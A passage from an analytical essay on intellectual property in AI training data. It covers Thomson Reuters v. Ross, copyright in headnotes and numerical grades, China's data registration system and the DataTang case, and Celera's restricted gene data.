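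LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The writers labelled every passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, and each memo had to include at least one passage with each label. They drew the questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which were "an easy way" to frame them.

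Suppose a judge wrote, "We see no reason why a tenant who has already reported a broken stair should bear the cost of falling on it." Westlaw's headnote might read, "A landlord who has notice of a defective stair is liable to a tenant injured on it." The memo's question would be, "Is a landlord who has notice of a defective stair liable to a tenant injured on it?" The judge's sentence would be a great answer. A passage about badly lit stairs might be topical, and one about late rent would be irrelevant.

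The memos therefore contained 100,000 to 150,000 graded answers. The passage marked "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross also benefited from an editor's judgment about which passage best supported the point.

### Six years in court

Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Ross closed in early 2021, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money, but the case continued. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in Delaware's federal trial court, ruled that a jury should decide whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use was fair. Two days before the trial, he postponed it and asked for new arguments. In February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue and decided much of the case for Thomson Reuters.

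Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had infringed 21,787 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal. Bibas looked closely at 2,830 of them, for which Ross's own expert had said that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the court opinions. Bibas decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. He wrote that he didn't need an expert to compare the texts because "I am myself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes", as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* reports. The other 90% of the claim would have to go to trial.

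The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeals court to decide a fair use defence in an AI training case. The court's clerk gave Ross until 3 November to seek a rehearing (PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). Ross then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, and Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court for review (Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, 2026). The Supreme Court accepts very few such requests.

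### Whether a headnote is original

The test for originality comes from *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about a telephone directory. Feist wanted to publish a directory covering the areas of 11 telephone companies in Kansas and asked each to license its listings. Only Rural Telephone refused. Feist used Rural's listings anyway, and 1,309 entries in its directory matched Rural's exactly, including four for people Rural invented to catch copiers.

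Feist still won. The Supreme Court reasoned that names and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody authors, and that alphabetical order is too obvious to be creative. Copyright requires only a little creativity, but effort can't replace it, so the work Rural had put into its directory made no difference.

Bibas called this threshold "extremely low", according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. He compared a headnote writer to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes a judge's sentence word for word could be original, because an editor chose that sentence from a long opinion. Ross answered that isolating a judge's sentence can't make it copyrightable (Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025)).

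The appeals court found Westlaw's headnotes original because editors choose which legal issue each one covers, how much of the facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point briefly and accurately. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that these choices show the "creative spark" that copyright requires (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The court reached this conclusion even though Westlaw's guidelines tell editors to generally follow the language of the judicial opinion. The judges had spent much of the June hearing on fair use rather than originality, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026).

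That is good news for vendors, whose annotators also work under detailed instructions. Still, Bibas picked the 2,243 headnotes partly because editors had worded them very differently from the judges' opinions, so they have a stronger claim to originality than a headnote that simply repeats a sentence from the opinion.

### When an idea and its wording merge

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, a copyright in the wording would in effect give its owner the idea too, so courts refuse to protect the wording. Lawyers say that the idea and its expression have merged.

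Several of Westlaw's competitors made this argument in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), which supported Ross. A headnote has to state a public rule of law accurately in a few words. The more accurate and concise it is, the fewer other ways there are to word it, so a competitor that has to avoid Westlaw's wording might state the law less accurately.

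The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected the argument because there are many ways to express a point of law from an opinion. In the broken stair example, LegalEase could have asked, "Can a tenant recover damages after falling on a stair they had reported as broken?" That question would have trained the search engine just as well. Westlaw's main rival, Lexis, also produces its own headnotes, mostly by quoting the courts.

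The Third Circuit also rejected Ross's argument that the headnotes were too close to the judicial opinions to be copyrighted. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, responded with a post by its director, Dave Hansen, titled *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS: The Court Gets Merger Wrong* (Authors Alliance, 2026).

The stair example favours the courts for a single headnote, but the objection is stronger for Westlaw's whole collection of about 28 million. Westlaw has probably stated most settled points of American law at least once, and common ones many times. Someone who writes fresh summaries of the same opinions will occasionally write nearly the same sentence. That isn't infringement if they wrote it independently, but they may have to prove that, because Bibas treated close resemblance as "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying".

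### Why the copying wasn't fair use

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts look at the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Bibas found that the nature of the work favored Ross because headnotes aren't very creative, and that the amount taken also favored Ross because its users never saw the headnotes. He found that the purpose and the market effect favored Thomson Reuters, and he gave those two factors more weight.

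In judging the purpose of a use, courts mainly ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. Earlier courts had allowed companies to copy whole student essays for a plagiarism checker and whole books for a search engine. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, looked for Bibas's reason for treating Ross differently. The closest he found was that Ross retrieved court opinions in answer to users' queries, much as Westlaw does with its headnotes.

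In a brief to the Third Circuit supporting Ross, Authors Alliance (2025) argued that copying a work to extract its facts and ideas is highly transformative, even if the original never appears in the output. It added that copying a work after being refused a licence isn't in itself evidence of bad faith. The court accepted that training an AI model was arguably a slightly different use but called it "minimally transformative at best", because it was a step towards a competing research service.

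Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had harmed it in three markets, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*:

- Ross was a substitute for Westlaw.
- Ross's copying took away Thomson Reuters' exclusive use of the headnotes in training its own AI tools.
- Ross deprived Thomson Reuters of a potential market in licences for AI training.

The evidence for the first was good. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices, and persuaded some law firms to switch. Montgomery-Reeves emphasised this competition when she summarised the court's decision.

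The third claim is more controversial because it can be circular. Every copier could have paid a fee, so if a lost fee counts as harm, every unlicensed use is harmful. Thomson Reuters' supporters replied that companies already buy and sell licences for AI training, so the market exists. Bibas agreed that harm to a potential market was enough. But Thomson Reuters had refused to license Ross, so it didn't lose a fee it had been willing to accept. Its real losses were the subscribers who left and its head start in training its own tools.

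This circularity would matter much less for expert annotations, because AI training is the market they are made for. A lab that trains on a leaked rubric takes what the vendor sells, so its fair use defence should be weaker than Ross's. A university that uses the same rubric to test chatbots, and publishes only the results, would have a better defence than the lab if it could never have afforded the rubric.

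The Third Circuit has been more lenient towards copiers whose work doesn't replace the original. It found that UpCodes, a website that posted technical standards adopted into law, had made transformative use of the standards even though it copied them word for word. Sterne Kessler explains that the standards organisation had failed to prove that the site was taking over its market.

Lawyers disagree about what the Ross ruling means for chatbots. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the position of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that headnotes are less creative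 than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them.

The Copyright Alliance has the better argument where a model's output replaces the work it learned from. That describes Ross quite well, but a chatbot trained on physicians' rankings doesn't sell rankings. A vendor of those rankings suing the chatbot's developer would do better to argue that it lost a sale when the developer didn't buy the file.

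### Used cars, coins and natural gas

The headnotes in the Ross case were sentences, so the ruling is of limited use for preference labels, which are letters, and for the many grades that are just numbers. But American courts have dealt with copied numbers before, in disputes over price lists.

*CCC v. Maclean Hunter* (1994) concerned the Red Book, a guide to used-car values. Its editors estimated what an average car of each model would be worth over the next six weeks. They studied a great deal of market data, but the final figures were their own professional predictions. CCC copied the figures into a computer service for insurers. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the Red Book's publisher because the estimates were original, as were many choices about how to present them, such as adjusting for mileage in steps of 5,000 miles.

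CCC argued that a car's value and the number expressing it had merged. The court distinguished ideas that explain how something works from ideas that reflect taste or opinion, and was willing to protect the second kind. Others could still study the market and publish a different estimate for the same car.

The appeals court for California and other western states followed this reasoning in *CDN v. Kapes* (1999). CDN published wholesale prices for collectible coins, which its editors worked out from auctions, advertisements and dealers' trades. Kapes, a coin dealer, used a computer program to turn wholesale prices into retail prices for his website. The court treated CDN's prices as original estimates because two editors with the same information could have chosen different figures.

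*NYMEX v. ICE* (2007) had the opposite outcome. NYMEX, a New York exchange, set an official settlement price each evening for contracts such as natural gas futures, and used it to work out what traders owed one another. It calculated some prices from trades near the close, while a committee used its judgment to set prices for less active contracts. A rival exchange, ICE, used these settlement prices for its own contracts.

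The New York appeals court saw a strong argument that NYMEX had discovered the market's price rather than created one, but it based its decision on merger, because there are very few ways to state the settlement price of a given contract. If NYMEX owned the number, nobody else could refer to the price without its permission. The same court had protected the Red Book's estimates 13 years earlier, so experts' choosing a number doesn't determine whether they own it.

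### From one label to a whole data set

These cases suggest that copyright in expert annotations gets stronger as they contain more words and more choices:

| What somebody copies | Example | Strength of the copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| One preference label | "A is better" | Almost none |
| One numerical grade | 8 out of 10 | Weak |
| A long list of grades based on opinion | 10,000 marks | Uncertain, perhaps fair in California |
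| A written critique | A paragraph on why B is dangerous | Strong for the wording |
| A rubric | Ten criteria with points | Good for the whole text, weak for the method |
| A selected data set | 500 cases chosen for difficulty | Good if the copier takes the selection |

When a physician says that answer A about warfarin is better than answer B, anyone who reports her verdict has to name the same letter, which is a clear case of merger. The US Copyright Office also refuses to register single words and short phrases. A vendor could argue that a full column of 10,000 labels expresses far more than one letter, because the labels can be combined in an astronomical number of ways. A copier would answer that each label is free to take and that their order follows the order of the questions. No appeals court appears to have decided this issue for AI labels.

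Whether copyright protects a grade depends on how the physician reached it. If she awarded 5 points for mentioning bleeding and 3 for suggesting another painkiller, the total of 8 is arithmetic. In *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), the Third Circuit refused copyright in part numbers for screws because a fixed numbering system dictated every digit. An overall mark based on the physician's impression of the answer looks more like the coin prices protected in *CDN v. Kapes*. Vendors in San Francisco, such as Scale AI, would prefer to sue there because that decision is binding.

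To win such a case, though, the vendor would have to argue that its grades are personal opinions, while its customers are paying for correct grades that other qualified physicians would agree with. The Ninth Circuit held in *Corbello v. Valli* (2020) that authors who present something as true can't later claim copyright in it by calling it invented, and a copier would surely cite that. Grades on easy questions, where every physician agrees, are likely to get the least protection, and grades on which physicians disagree may get more. Copyright therefore gives vendors little reason to make their grades more accurate.

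A written critique is the closest match to a headnote. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference explained each choice in a sentence or two, which is about the same length. Turning a critique into a question wouldn't avoid infringement, as Ross discovered, but a copier could make the same point in entirely new words, or delete the critiques and keep the labels. Asking annotators for reasons would therefore give a vendor more to own, but it wouldn't protect the labels.

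Rubrics raise a further problem because American copyright excludes systems and methods. A competitor may adopt the idea of giving 5 points for a bleeding warning, but it can't copy a page of carefully worded criteria along with the writer's choice of what to include and how much each item counts. Others could probably use the 119 principles that the ClinAlign team drew from its rubrics without permission if they wrote them in their own words.

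*Feist* allows copyright in the original selection or arrangement of a data set even when the individual entries are unprotected. A vendor that tests 20,000 questions and picks 500 that reveal different kinds of unsafe advice has made a creative selection, but a vendor that includes every question it received has not. The first vendor's copyright covers only the selection, so a competitor could take 100 of the labels and mix them with thousands from elsewhere.

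Limits on damages also reduce what the right is worth. Statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving any loss, can't exceed $150,000 per work, and the parts of a compilation count together as one work. To claim them, the owner must usually have registered the work before the copying began. Without that registration, the vendor of the $3m data set would have to prove that it lost a sale or that the copier profited from the data. The vendor could also ask a court to stop the copying, which might worry a lab more than the damages.

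### Did copyright lead anyone to write the headnotes?

Westlaw's publisher, West, began selling court opinions in the 1870s, and its editors wrote headnotes so that lawyers could find cases. This was more than a century before anyone trained an AI model on the headnotes, so they aren't evidence that demand for training data, or a right to control training, leads anyone to create expert annotations.

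Copyright may have helped West sell its research service. The Supreme Court accepted copyright in a law reporter's headnotes as early as 1888, so West has had it for almost all of its history, and there is no obvious before-and-after comparison. Westlaw also charges for access and uses contracts to limit what subscribers may do. Those fees and contracts might have been enough to fund the headnotes without copyright.

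Lexis's headnotes are a small piece of evidence that copyright does increase production. If Lexis could have copied Westlaw's headnotes freely, it would have had much less reason to write its own. Lawyers now have two collections, which sometimes cover different points from the same case, but much of the second repeats the work of the first.

The data Ross ordered are more useful for judging expert annotations. Ross paid LegalEase to produce at least 100,000 graded answers, even though each label on its own had almost no chance of copyright protection. Ross wanted the answers for its own product and could keep them to itself, so its need for them was enough reason to commission them.

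### What Thomson Reuters' refusal prevented

Ross's search engine was useful enough that law firms paid for it, and it closed during the lawsuit. The case is therefore good evidence that a right can keep a competitor from using data. Headnotes are original enough for copyright, so Thomson Reuters could refuse Ross a licence to train on them while using them to train its own search tool, WestSearch Plus. *Feist* also began with a refused licence, but the competitor in that case could use the listings anyway because they were facts.

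People usually defend the refusal by arguing that free copying would have undercut the product that paid for the headnotes. If every competitor could show all 28 million headnotes to its own subscribers, Westlaw would have trouble charging extra for them, and Thomson Reuters might employ fewer editors. This is the same free-rider problem as in the $3m example, and it is a good reason to stop competitors from republishing the collection.

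That argument is less convincing for what Ross did. Ross says it used about 25,000 headnotes, less than 0.1% of the collection. Its customers never saw any of them. If LegalEase had written the questions from scratch, Ross could have offered much the same service, and the same law firms might have left Westlaw. Thomson Reuters would then have lost those subscribers to ordinary competition, which copyright isn't supposed to prevent.

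Thomson Reuters could reply that Ross's program served the same purpose as the headnotes without displaying them. A lawyer who gets the right passage directly doesn't need a headnote to find it. If this became common, Westlaw would lose revenue even though nobody republished its headnotes, and the next publisher might not pay to create a similar collection. That would be a serious problem if AI developers kept needing new headnotes. But Ross needed a fixed set of examples, and once trained, its program could search new opinions that no Westlaw editor had read.

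Bibas thought Ross could have created everything it needed, or hired LegalEase to create it, without copying. If writing a new question and finding the best passage had taken an extra half hour per memo, at $40 an hour, 25,000 memos would have cost an extra $500,000. A start-up might have been able to afford that, so the copyright in the headnotes didn't have to keep Ross out of the market. But Ross would have needed to know at the start that it couldn't copy the headnotes, and even the judge who eventually ruled that way had first thought a jury should decide.

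## China's registration of data sets

A public register that records who has which rights in a data set before a dispute begins could reduce the kind of uncertainty Ross faced. China issued its first certificates for data in December 2022 and had issued more than 48,000 by the end of 2025.

### Three rights instead of one owner

The registers are based on a December 2022 policy document known as the "Data Twenty Measures". As Huang, Fan and Song of Zhejiang University explain in a 2026 blog post, it separates three rights, which are to hold data, to process and use them, and to sell products and services made from them. It avoids the question of who owns the data.

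The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, defined the three rights more fully in its trial registration guidelines of April 2026, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026). The first right lets someone keep lawfully obtained data, or have somebody else keep them. The second covers processing, combining and analysing data, either to improve the holder's own business or to make new data. The third covers supplying data to others, for example by selling or licensing them or offering them as security for a loan.

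A hospital with a collection of patients' questions could keep the right to hold them while allowing a data vendor to process them, so that physicians can write and grade answers. The vendor might also get the right to sell the graded answers, without anyone having to decide who owns the finished file.

One company can register all three rights or only one. More unusually, several companies can have the same right in the same data. If two companies lawfully hold copies of a file, both could register the right to sell it. The certificate therefore records what its holder may do, but it doesn't by itself oblige others not to use the data, whereas a property right would.

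Under the guidelines, a company that processes data for a client can't register any rights in the results unless a law or the contract provides otherwise. If a lab orders 2,000 annotated contracts, for example, the lab can register them but the vendor normally can't. A vendor that produces graded medical answers before it has a buyer could register all three rights, provided it was entitled to use the questions and answers it started from.

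When companies combine their data without agreeing on who gets which rights, each may register the rights to hold and use the result, but needs the others' consent to register the right to sell it. Any partner can therefore block sales but not use, which limits the harm from an anticommons.

### What an applicant must show

China's intellectual property office started a separate register before the National Data Administration existed. *《深圳市数据知识产权登记管理办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》起草说明*, an official note on Shenzhen's draft rules, dates the country's first certificates to 9 December 2022. The two systems now overlap:

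| | Data intellectual property | Data property rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Regional intellectual property offices, under the national one | Organisations approved by the National Data Administration |
| What it covers | Processed data sets | Raw and processed data, and data products and services |
| What applicants must show | Lawful collection, processing, practical value and intellectual effort (Zhejiang's criteria) | An accurate description, a lawful source and a clear claim to each right |
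| Certificates | More than 48,000 by the end of 2025 | More than 380 in Xiamen and Hangzhou by April 2026 |

Shanghai's rules for the first system, *上海市数据产品知识产权登记存证暂行办法* (上海市知识产权局、上海市数据局, 2024), similarly require "substantial processing and innovative labour". A file of expert annotations would probably qualify in either place. The vendor could use its contracts with the physicians to prove a lawful source. Zhejiang also requires the data to have been cleaned, anonymised or otherwise transformed by computer, which most vendors already do before delivery.

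None of these criteria requires the physicians' judgments to be correct. The national guidelines encourage registrars to work with organisations that assess data quality, but an applicant can get a certificate without an assessment.

A registration under the national guidelines normally lasts up to five years, and the holder can renew it. The name of the data set and a short description usually appear on a public website, and others then have five working days to object. AI labs work to hide what they order, so publication might deter them. However, an applicant with a good reason can ask the registrar not to publish the entry.

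### DataTang's 200 hours of speech

The first court case to test a certificate involved DataTang, a Beijing company that sells training data. It had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin from consenting speakers and obtained a certificate for the collection. It had put 200 of those hours online under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Yinmu, a Shanghai company that stores and annotates data, offered the same 200 hours on its website to attract members.

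DataTang sued Yinmu for infringing its property right in the data, its copyright and its trade secrets, and for unfair competition. Yinmu replied that the recordings were openly available and that it had followed the licence's rules on attribution and non-commercial use. The Beijing Internet Court awarded DataTang RMB 100,000 (about $14,000) plus RMB 2,300 in costs.

Yinmu appealed to the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. According to Huang and colleagues, the first court had relied on trade secret law, and the appeal court corrected this because DataTang had made the recordings public. The collection didn't qualify for copyright either, since its selection and arrangement weren't original. But the appeal court upheld the award for unfair competition, because Yinmu had broken the non-commercial terms and used a competitor's resources to promote its own platform.

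The judges treated compliance with an open licence as an important test of business ethics in the data trade, according to 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from Beijing's rule-of-law office. They accepted the certificate as preliminary evidence that DataTang held the recordings and had collected them lawfully, but Yinmu could have produced evidence to the contrary. They limited the certificate's role because they didn't want to give an administrative document too much force before the legislature had decided what rights in data should exist.

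*Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies* (Wu and Dong, 2025) draws a sequence of tests from the case. A public data set with an original selection or arrangement should get copyright protection. One that people in the field can't readily obtain can be a trade secret. If a data set is public and unoriginal, the only claim left is unfair competition, which depends on how the copier behaved. A leaked column of preference labels would often belong in that last group, for which American law offers very little protection.

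The ruling upheld the conditions of an open release. Researchers could keep using the 200 hours for free, and only a competitor had to stop. Companies have less reason to withhold their data if they can rely on courts to enforce such conditions, so protection may have made useful data more available in this case.

The case is much weaker evidence that registration leads anyone to make data. The parties were already at trial in December 2023, a year after China issued its first certificates, so DataTang had probably recorded the speech before it could register it. DataTang also has other protection for what it sells. In its annual report, *2024 年度报告* (数据堂, 2025), it declined to name its customers, partly because its sales contracts contain confidentiality clauses.

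Other companies have won much larger sums. A court in Nanjing awarded RMB 30m, including punitive damages, in a dispute over business analytics from Alibaba's shopping platforms. The court also treated a certificate as important evidence but based liability on trade secret and unfair-competition law.

Companies can also win copying cases without a certificate. In one case in the Beijing casebook, a company that copied more than 50,000 short videos from a rival's app had to pay RMB 5m for unfair competition. In another, an app maker had copied the AI model behind a competitor's filter for turning faces into cartoons. Experts found the two models nearly identical, down to flaws in the pictures they produced, and the defendant couldn't show that its model had been developed independently. The court awarded RMB 1.5m plus expenses. A vendor will seldom have such clear evidence that a lab trained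 on its labels, but it would benefit if judges expected the lab to explain where its data came from.

### Who registers, and why

The 17 pilot regions of the intellectual property system had received more than 100,000 applications by the end of 2025. Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai, accounts for a large part of the total. By September 2025, it had received over 58,000 applications in a little more than two years and issued more than 24,000 certificates, according to eHangzhou's *Zhejiang issues data certificates to encourage innovation* (2025). Shanghai received 348 applications in the four months after it introduced its own new rules, according to China Daily's *Shanghai receives 348 applications so far for data IP registration* (2025).

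That is roughly 2,100 applications a month in Zhejiang and fewer than 90 in Shanghai. Zhejiang's economy is less than twice the size of Shanghai's, and its companies are unlikely to need 25 times as much protection. Local policy is a better explanation for the gap. Zhejiang's register is free, as *为企新增免费公共服务 这个“智慧”平台上线* (李 and 彭, 2023) reported at its launch, and it accepts applicants from other provinces. The provincial government also set a target of RMB 20bn in value from using registered data by the end of 2027. Under the national guidelines, a certificate can help a company qualify for programmes that support data businesses.

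A survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang provides the best evidence on what companies do with their certificates. The researchers randomly sampled data sets registered between January and November 2025, balancing the sample across 20 industries and the province's 11 main administrative areas, and report a response rate of 93.2%. About 92% of the registrants were businesses, most of them private Chinese companies in software, trade or manufacturing.

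Huang and colleagues work at one of the two centres that ran the survey. The other centre belongs to the provincial intellectual property administration, which oversees the register. Huang and colleagues might therefore read the results favourably, and registrants might hesitate to criticise the register to people connected with it. But the figures on commercial use are more believable because they are not especially flattering.

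Registrants' three main motives were to develop products or set product standards, to improve their reputation, and to prevent imitation. Only 171 of them, or 16.3%, had put their registered data to any commercial use. The published table gives percentages for each kind of use without stating what they are percentages of. It must be the 171, because 75.4% had developed their own products, and 75.4% of 1,049 would be 791 people. Every percentage in the table also corresponds to a whole number out of 171. Converted into people, the main results are:

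| Commercial use | Registrants | Share of all 1,049 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own products or services | 129 | 12.3% |
| Recording the data as an asset in their accounts | 33 | 3.1% |
| Licensing | 26 | 2.5% |
| Help in getting finance | 25 | 2.4% |
| Transfer and licensing combined | 24 | 2.3% |
| Transfer | 13 | 1.2% |

Because some registrants appear in more than one row, the two kinds of licensing together account for at most 50 people, or 4.8% of the sample. This might underestimate the eventual number, since they had all registered in the same year and a licensing deal can take longer than that. The register is supposed to help data circulate, but so far it has mostly recorded data that companies use themselves.

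The registrants don't value their data highly either. More than half said the price they would have accepted on the day they got the certificate was below RMB 100,000. Sales of related products and services averaged RMB 4.54m a year per registered data set, but a few large companies could have raised that average a great deal. Those sales also depend on staff, technology and customers, so they don't measure what the data or the certificate contributed.

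Banks appear to have made more use of the certificates than data buyers. By June 2025, registered data had helped companies raise more than RMB 10bn in finance, compared with about RMB 580m in trading and licensing (杨, 陈 and 封, 2026, *数据知识产权保护与企业数据技术创新*). A loan might pay for new data, but it doesn't give anyone else access to the data used as collateral.

### China's boom in training data

China is producing more training data. The number of data sets that the government defines as "high-quality" rose by 61% in 2025 to more than 110,000. By July 2026 the number had reached 120,000, and about 140,000 people worked in data annotation in seven pilot cities, according to 第一财经's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (2026).

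The total volume of these data sets grew much faster than their number, from about 908 petabytes at the end of 2025 to more than 1,565 in June 2026. Volume is a poor measure of how much expert judgment they contain. Video or sensor readings can quickly fill a petabyte (a million gigabytes), whereas all 7,034 of ClinAlign's rubrics would fit on an ordinary phone.

Registration is only one of many possible causes of this growth. In its June 2026 plan, reprinted in 第一财经's *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026), the government sets goals for 2028 and promises to develop leading annotation companies. It also calls for university courses in annotation, a system for certifying experts, and more expert work on data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The three data rights are one item among many in the plan.

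Even without registration, AI developers would have wanted more data. *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (邱, 2026) reports that in November 2026 officials said developers used to care whether data existed at all, and now want enough of the right data at a high standard. Without a register, American vendors have seen the same shift towards experts.

杨 and colleagues made the most serious attempt to isolate the effect of the intellectual property pilots. They compared listed companies in the first eight pilot regions with listed companies elsewhere from 2015 to 2024, using an AI model to identify patents on data technology. The two groups followed similar trends before the pilots. Afterwards, patenting rose more in the pilot regions. The difference was about 36% of the average, with both measured on the study's logarithmic scale. Companies in the pilot regions also advertised more data jobs and reported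 more data assets, and more new data businesses opened there.

This study is better evidence than a count of certificates because it has a comparison group. But the first certificates appeared nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the AI boom that followed probably helped companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which were all in the first pilots, more than those in poorer provinces. The study adjusts for industry trends and local economic conditions, but it can't fully separate a software company's reaction to the pilot from its reaction to ChatGPT. It also measures patents rather than data sets, and a company can patent a better way to store data without paying physicians to grade answers.

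### Misconduct or ownership

Chinese courts have protected data mainly by punishing unfair conduct. In October 2025, a change in the law made this more explicit by banning businesses from obtaining or using a competitor's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion or getting around technical protection.

Japan adopted a similar approach in a 2018 amendment to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which took effect in July 2019. The rule covers large electronic data sets that a business supplies to selected recipients and protects with passwords or similar controls, and it doesn't require registration. It forbids taking such data by theft, fraud or hacking, and forbids recipients from using the data in bad faith for certain wrongful purposes. It also covers third parties who know about the misconduct when they acquire the data. Those who don't know can generally keep using their copy, but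 may have to stop passing it on once they find out.

The Japanese rule would suit a vendor that sells one file of graded answers to several labs. It probably wouldn't have helped DataTang, because it excludes information the public can get for free. Japanese courts appear to have applied the rule very rarely. That could mean that the rule deters misconduct, that contracts already prevent it, or that companies ignore the rule, so the small number of cases is little evidence of how the rule affects the supply of data.

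In the example of the $3m data set, the vendor could lose one of its five customers and still cover its costs, but not two. All five are AI labs with lawyers, and a lab that receives a complete file of physicians' grades from an unofficial source will usually know or suspect that something is wrong. A rule against misconduct would therefore deter many of the copiers whose money the vendor needs. Those it doesn't cover are mostly innocent recipients, such as a small developer who finds the file on a public website, and few of them would have paid $0.8m.

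A rule against misconduct also hinders useful work less than an ownership right would. The university with $20,000 isn't the vendor's competitor, and if it gets the data honestly, it faces little risk under unfair-competition law. Under an ownership right, it would need permission, possibly from several owners, however it got the data.

Ownership still has the advantage when nobody can prove what the copier knew, which was the weak point of xAI's suit against OpenAI. A register could help prove this without making anyone an owner. Under the Chinese guidelines, applicants may deposit a digital fingerprint of their data, a short code computed from the file. If labs could check new files against the register, a lab that trained on a registered file anyway would find it hard to claim ignorance. Simple fingerprints stop matching when somebody reformats the file, so the register would need fingerprints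 of individual questions and answers, or some other method that tolerates small changes.

The main drawback of relying on misconduct is uncertainty. Yinmu lost under a general clause that requires businesses to act honestly and follow business ethics, and a developer can't easily tell in advance what judges will consider ethical. In the Beijing casebook, judges warn that courts could restrict too much if they stretch this clause. Japan's list of forbidden acts is easier to follow, though it would need an addition to cover a company that breaks the terms of an open release.

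## Gene sequences sold under licence: the Celera case

A study of human genes gives a figure for how much useful work protection prevents, which neither Europe's database right nor the lawsuit against Ross provides. Between 2001 and 2003, the American company Celera restricted the use of its data on about 1,700 genes, while a public project gave its data away. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, by the economist Heidi Williams (2013), compares later research on the two groups of genes.

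### What Celera sold

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. The Human Genome Project, funded mainly by the US government and the British charity the Wellcome Trust, began in 1990 and aimed to sequence all human DNA by 2005. In 1996 its leaders agreed that laboratories should post new sequences online, daily if possible. According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), daily release helped the laboratories coordinate and check their work, and made genes of unknown function harder to patent.

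In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. John Sulston, who ran the public project's main British centre, recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002) that the company had at least $300m from Perkin-Elmer, which also owned the maker of the sequencing machines used in almost all the public laboratories.

Celera and the public project both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003. Between those dates, some genes were available only from Celera. Anyone could view them on its website or order a free DVD, but only after agreeing not to commercialise or redistribute the data. Academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. Celera also kept its data out of GenBank, the public database where scientists normally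 look for sequences, as Russo reported in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*.

Academics could download only a million letters of DNA a week for free, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. That was plenty for someone studying one gene, but copying the whole genome at that rate would have taken about 56 years. Drug companies paid $5m to $15m a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone wanting to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence.

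Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said that companies such as Amgen and Novartis signed up anyway because they "didn't want to wait for it". At its peak, Celera had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers.

Celera relied on contracts and control of access. It had no property right in the data, and anyone else could sequence the same genes. The case is therefore evidence about how restrictions affect later research, whatever their legal basis.

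### Comparing Celera's genes with the rest

Williams traced 27,882 genes and identified 1,682 that only Celera had sequenced by the end of 2001. She compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced that year.

To measure research, she used a catalogue of human genes and the traits they influence, such as diseases. For each gene, she counted the papers the catalogue cited and noted whether it listed a link to a trait, and how certain that link was. To measure product development, she checked whether any laboratory in a genetic testing directory offered a test based on the gene in 2009. Companies may keep research results to themselves, but they have good reason to advertise the tests they sell.

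| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 | Gap | Gap after adjusting for earlier research | Adjusted gap as a share of the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 15% |
| Any link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 16.2 points | 15.8 points | 35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 2.7 points | 1.7 points | 21% |
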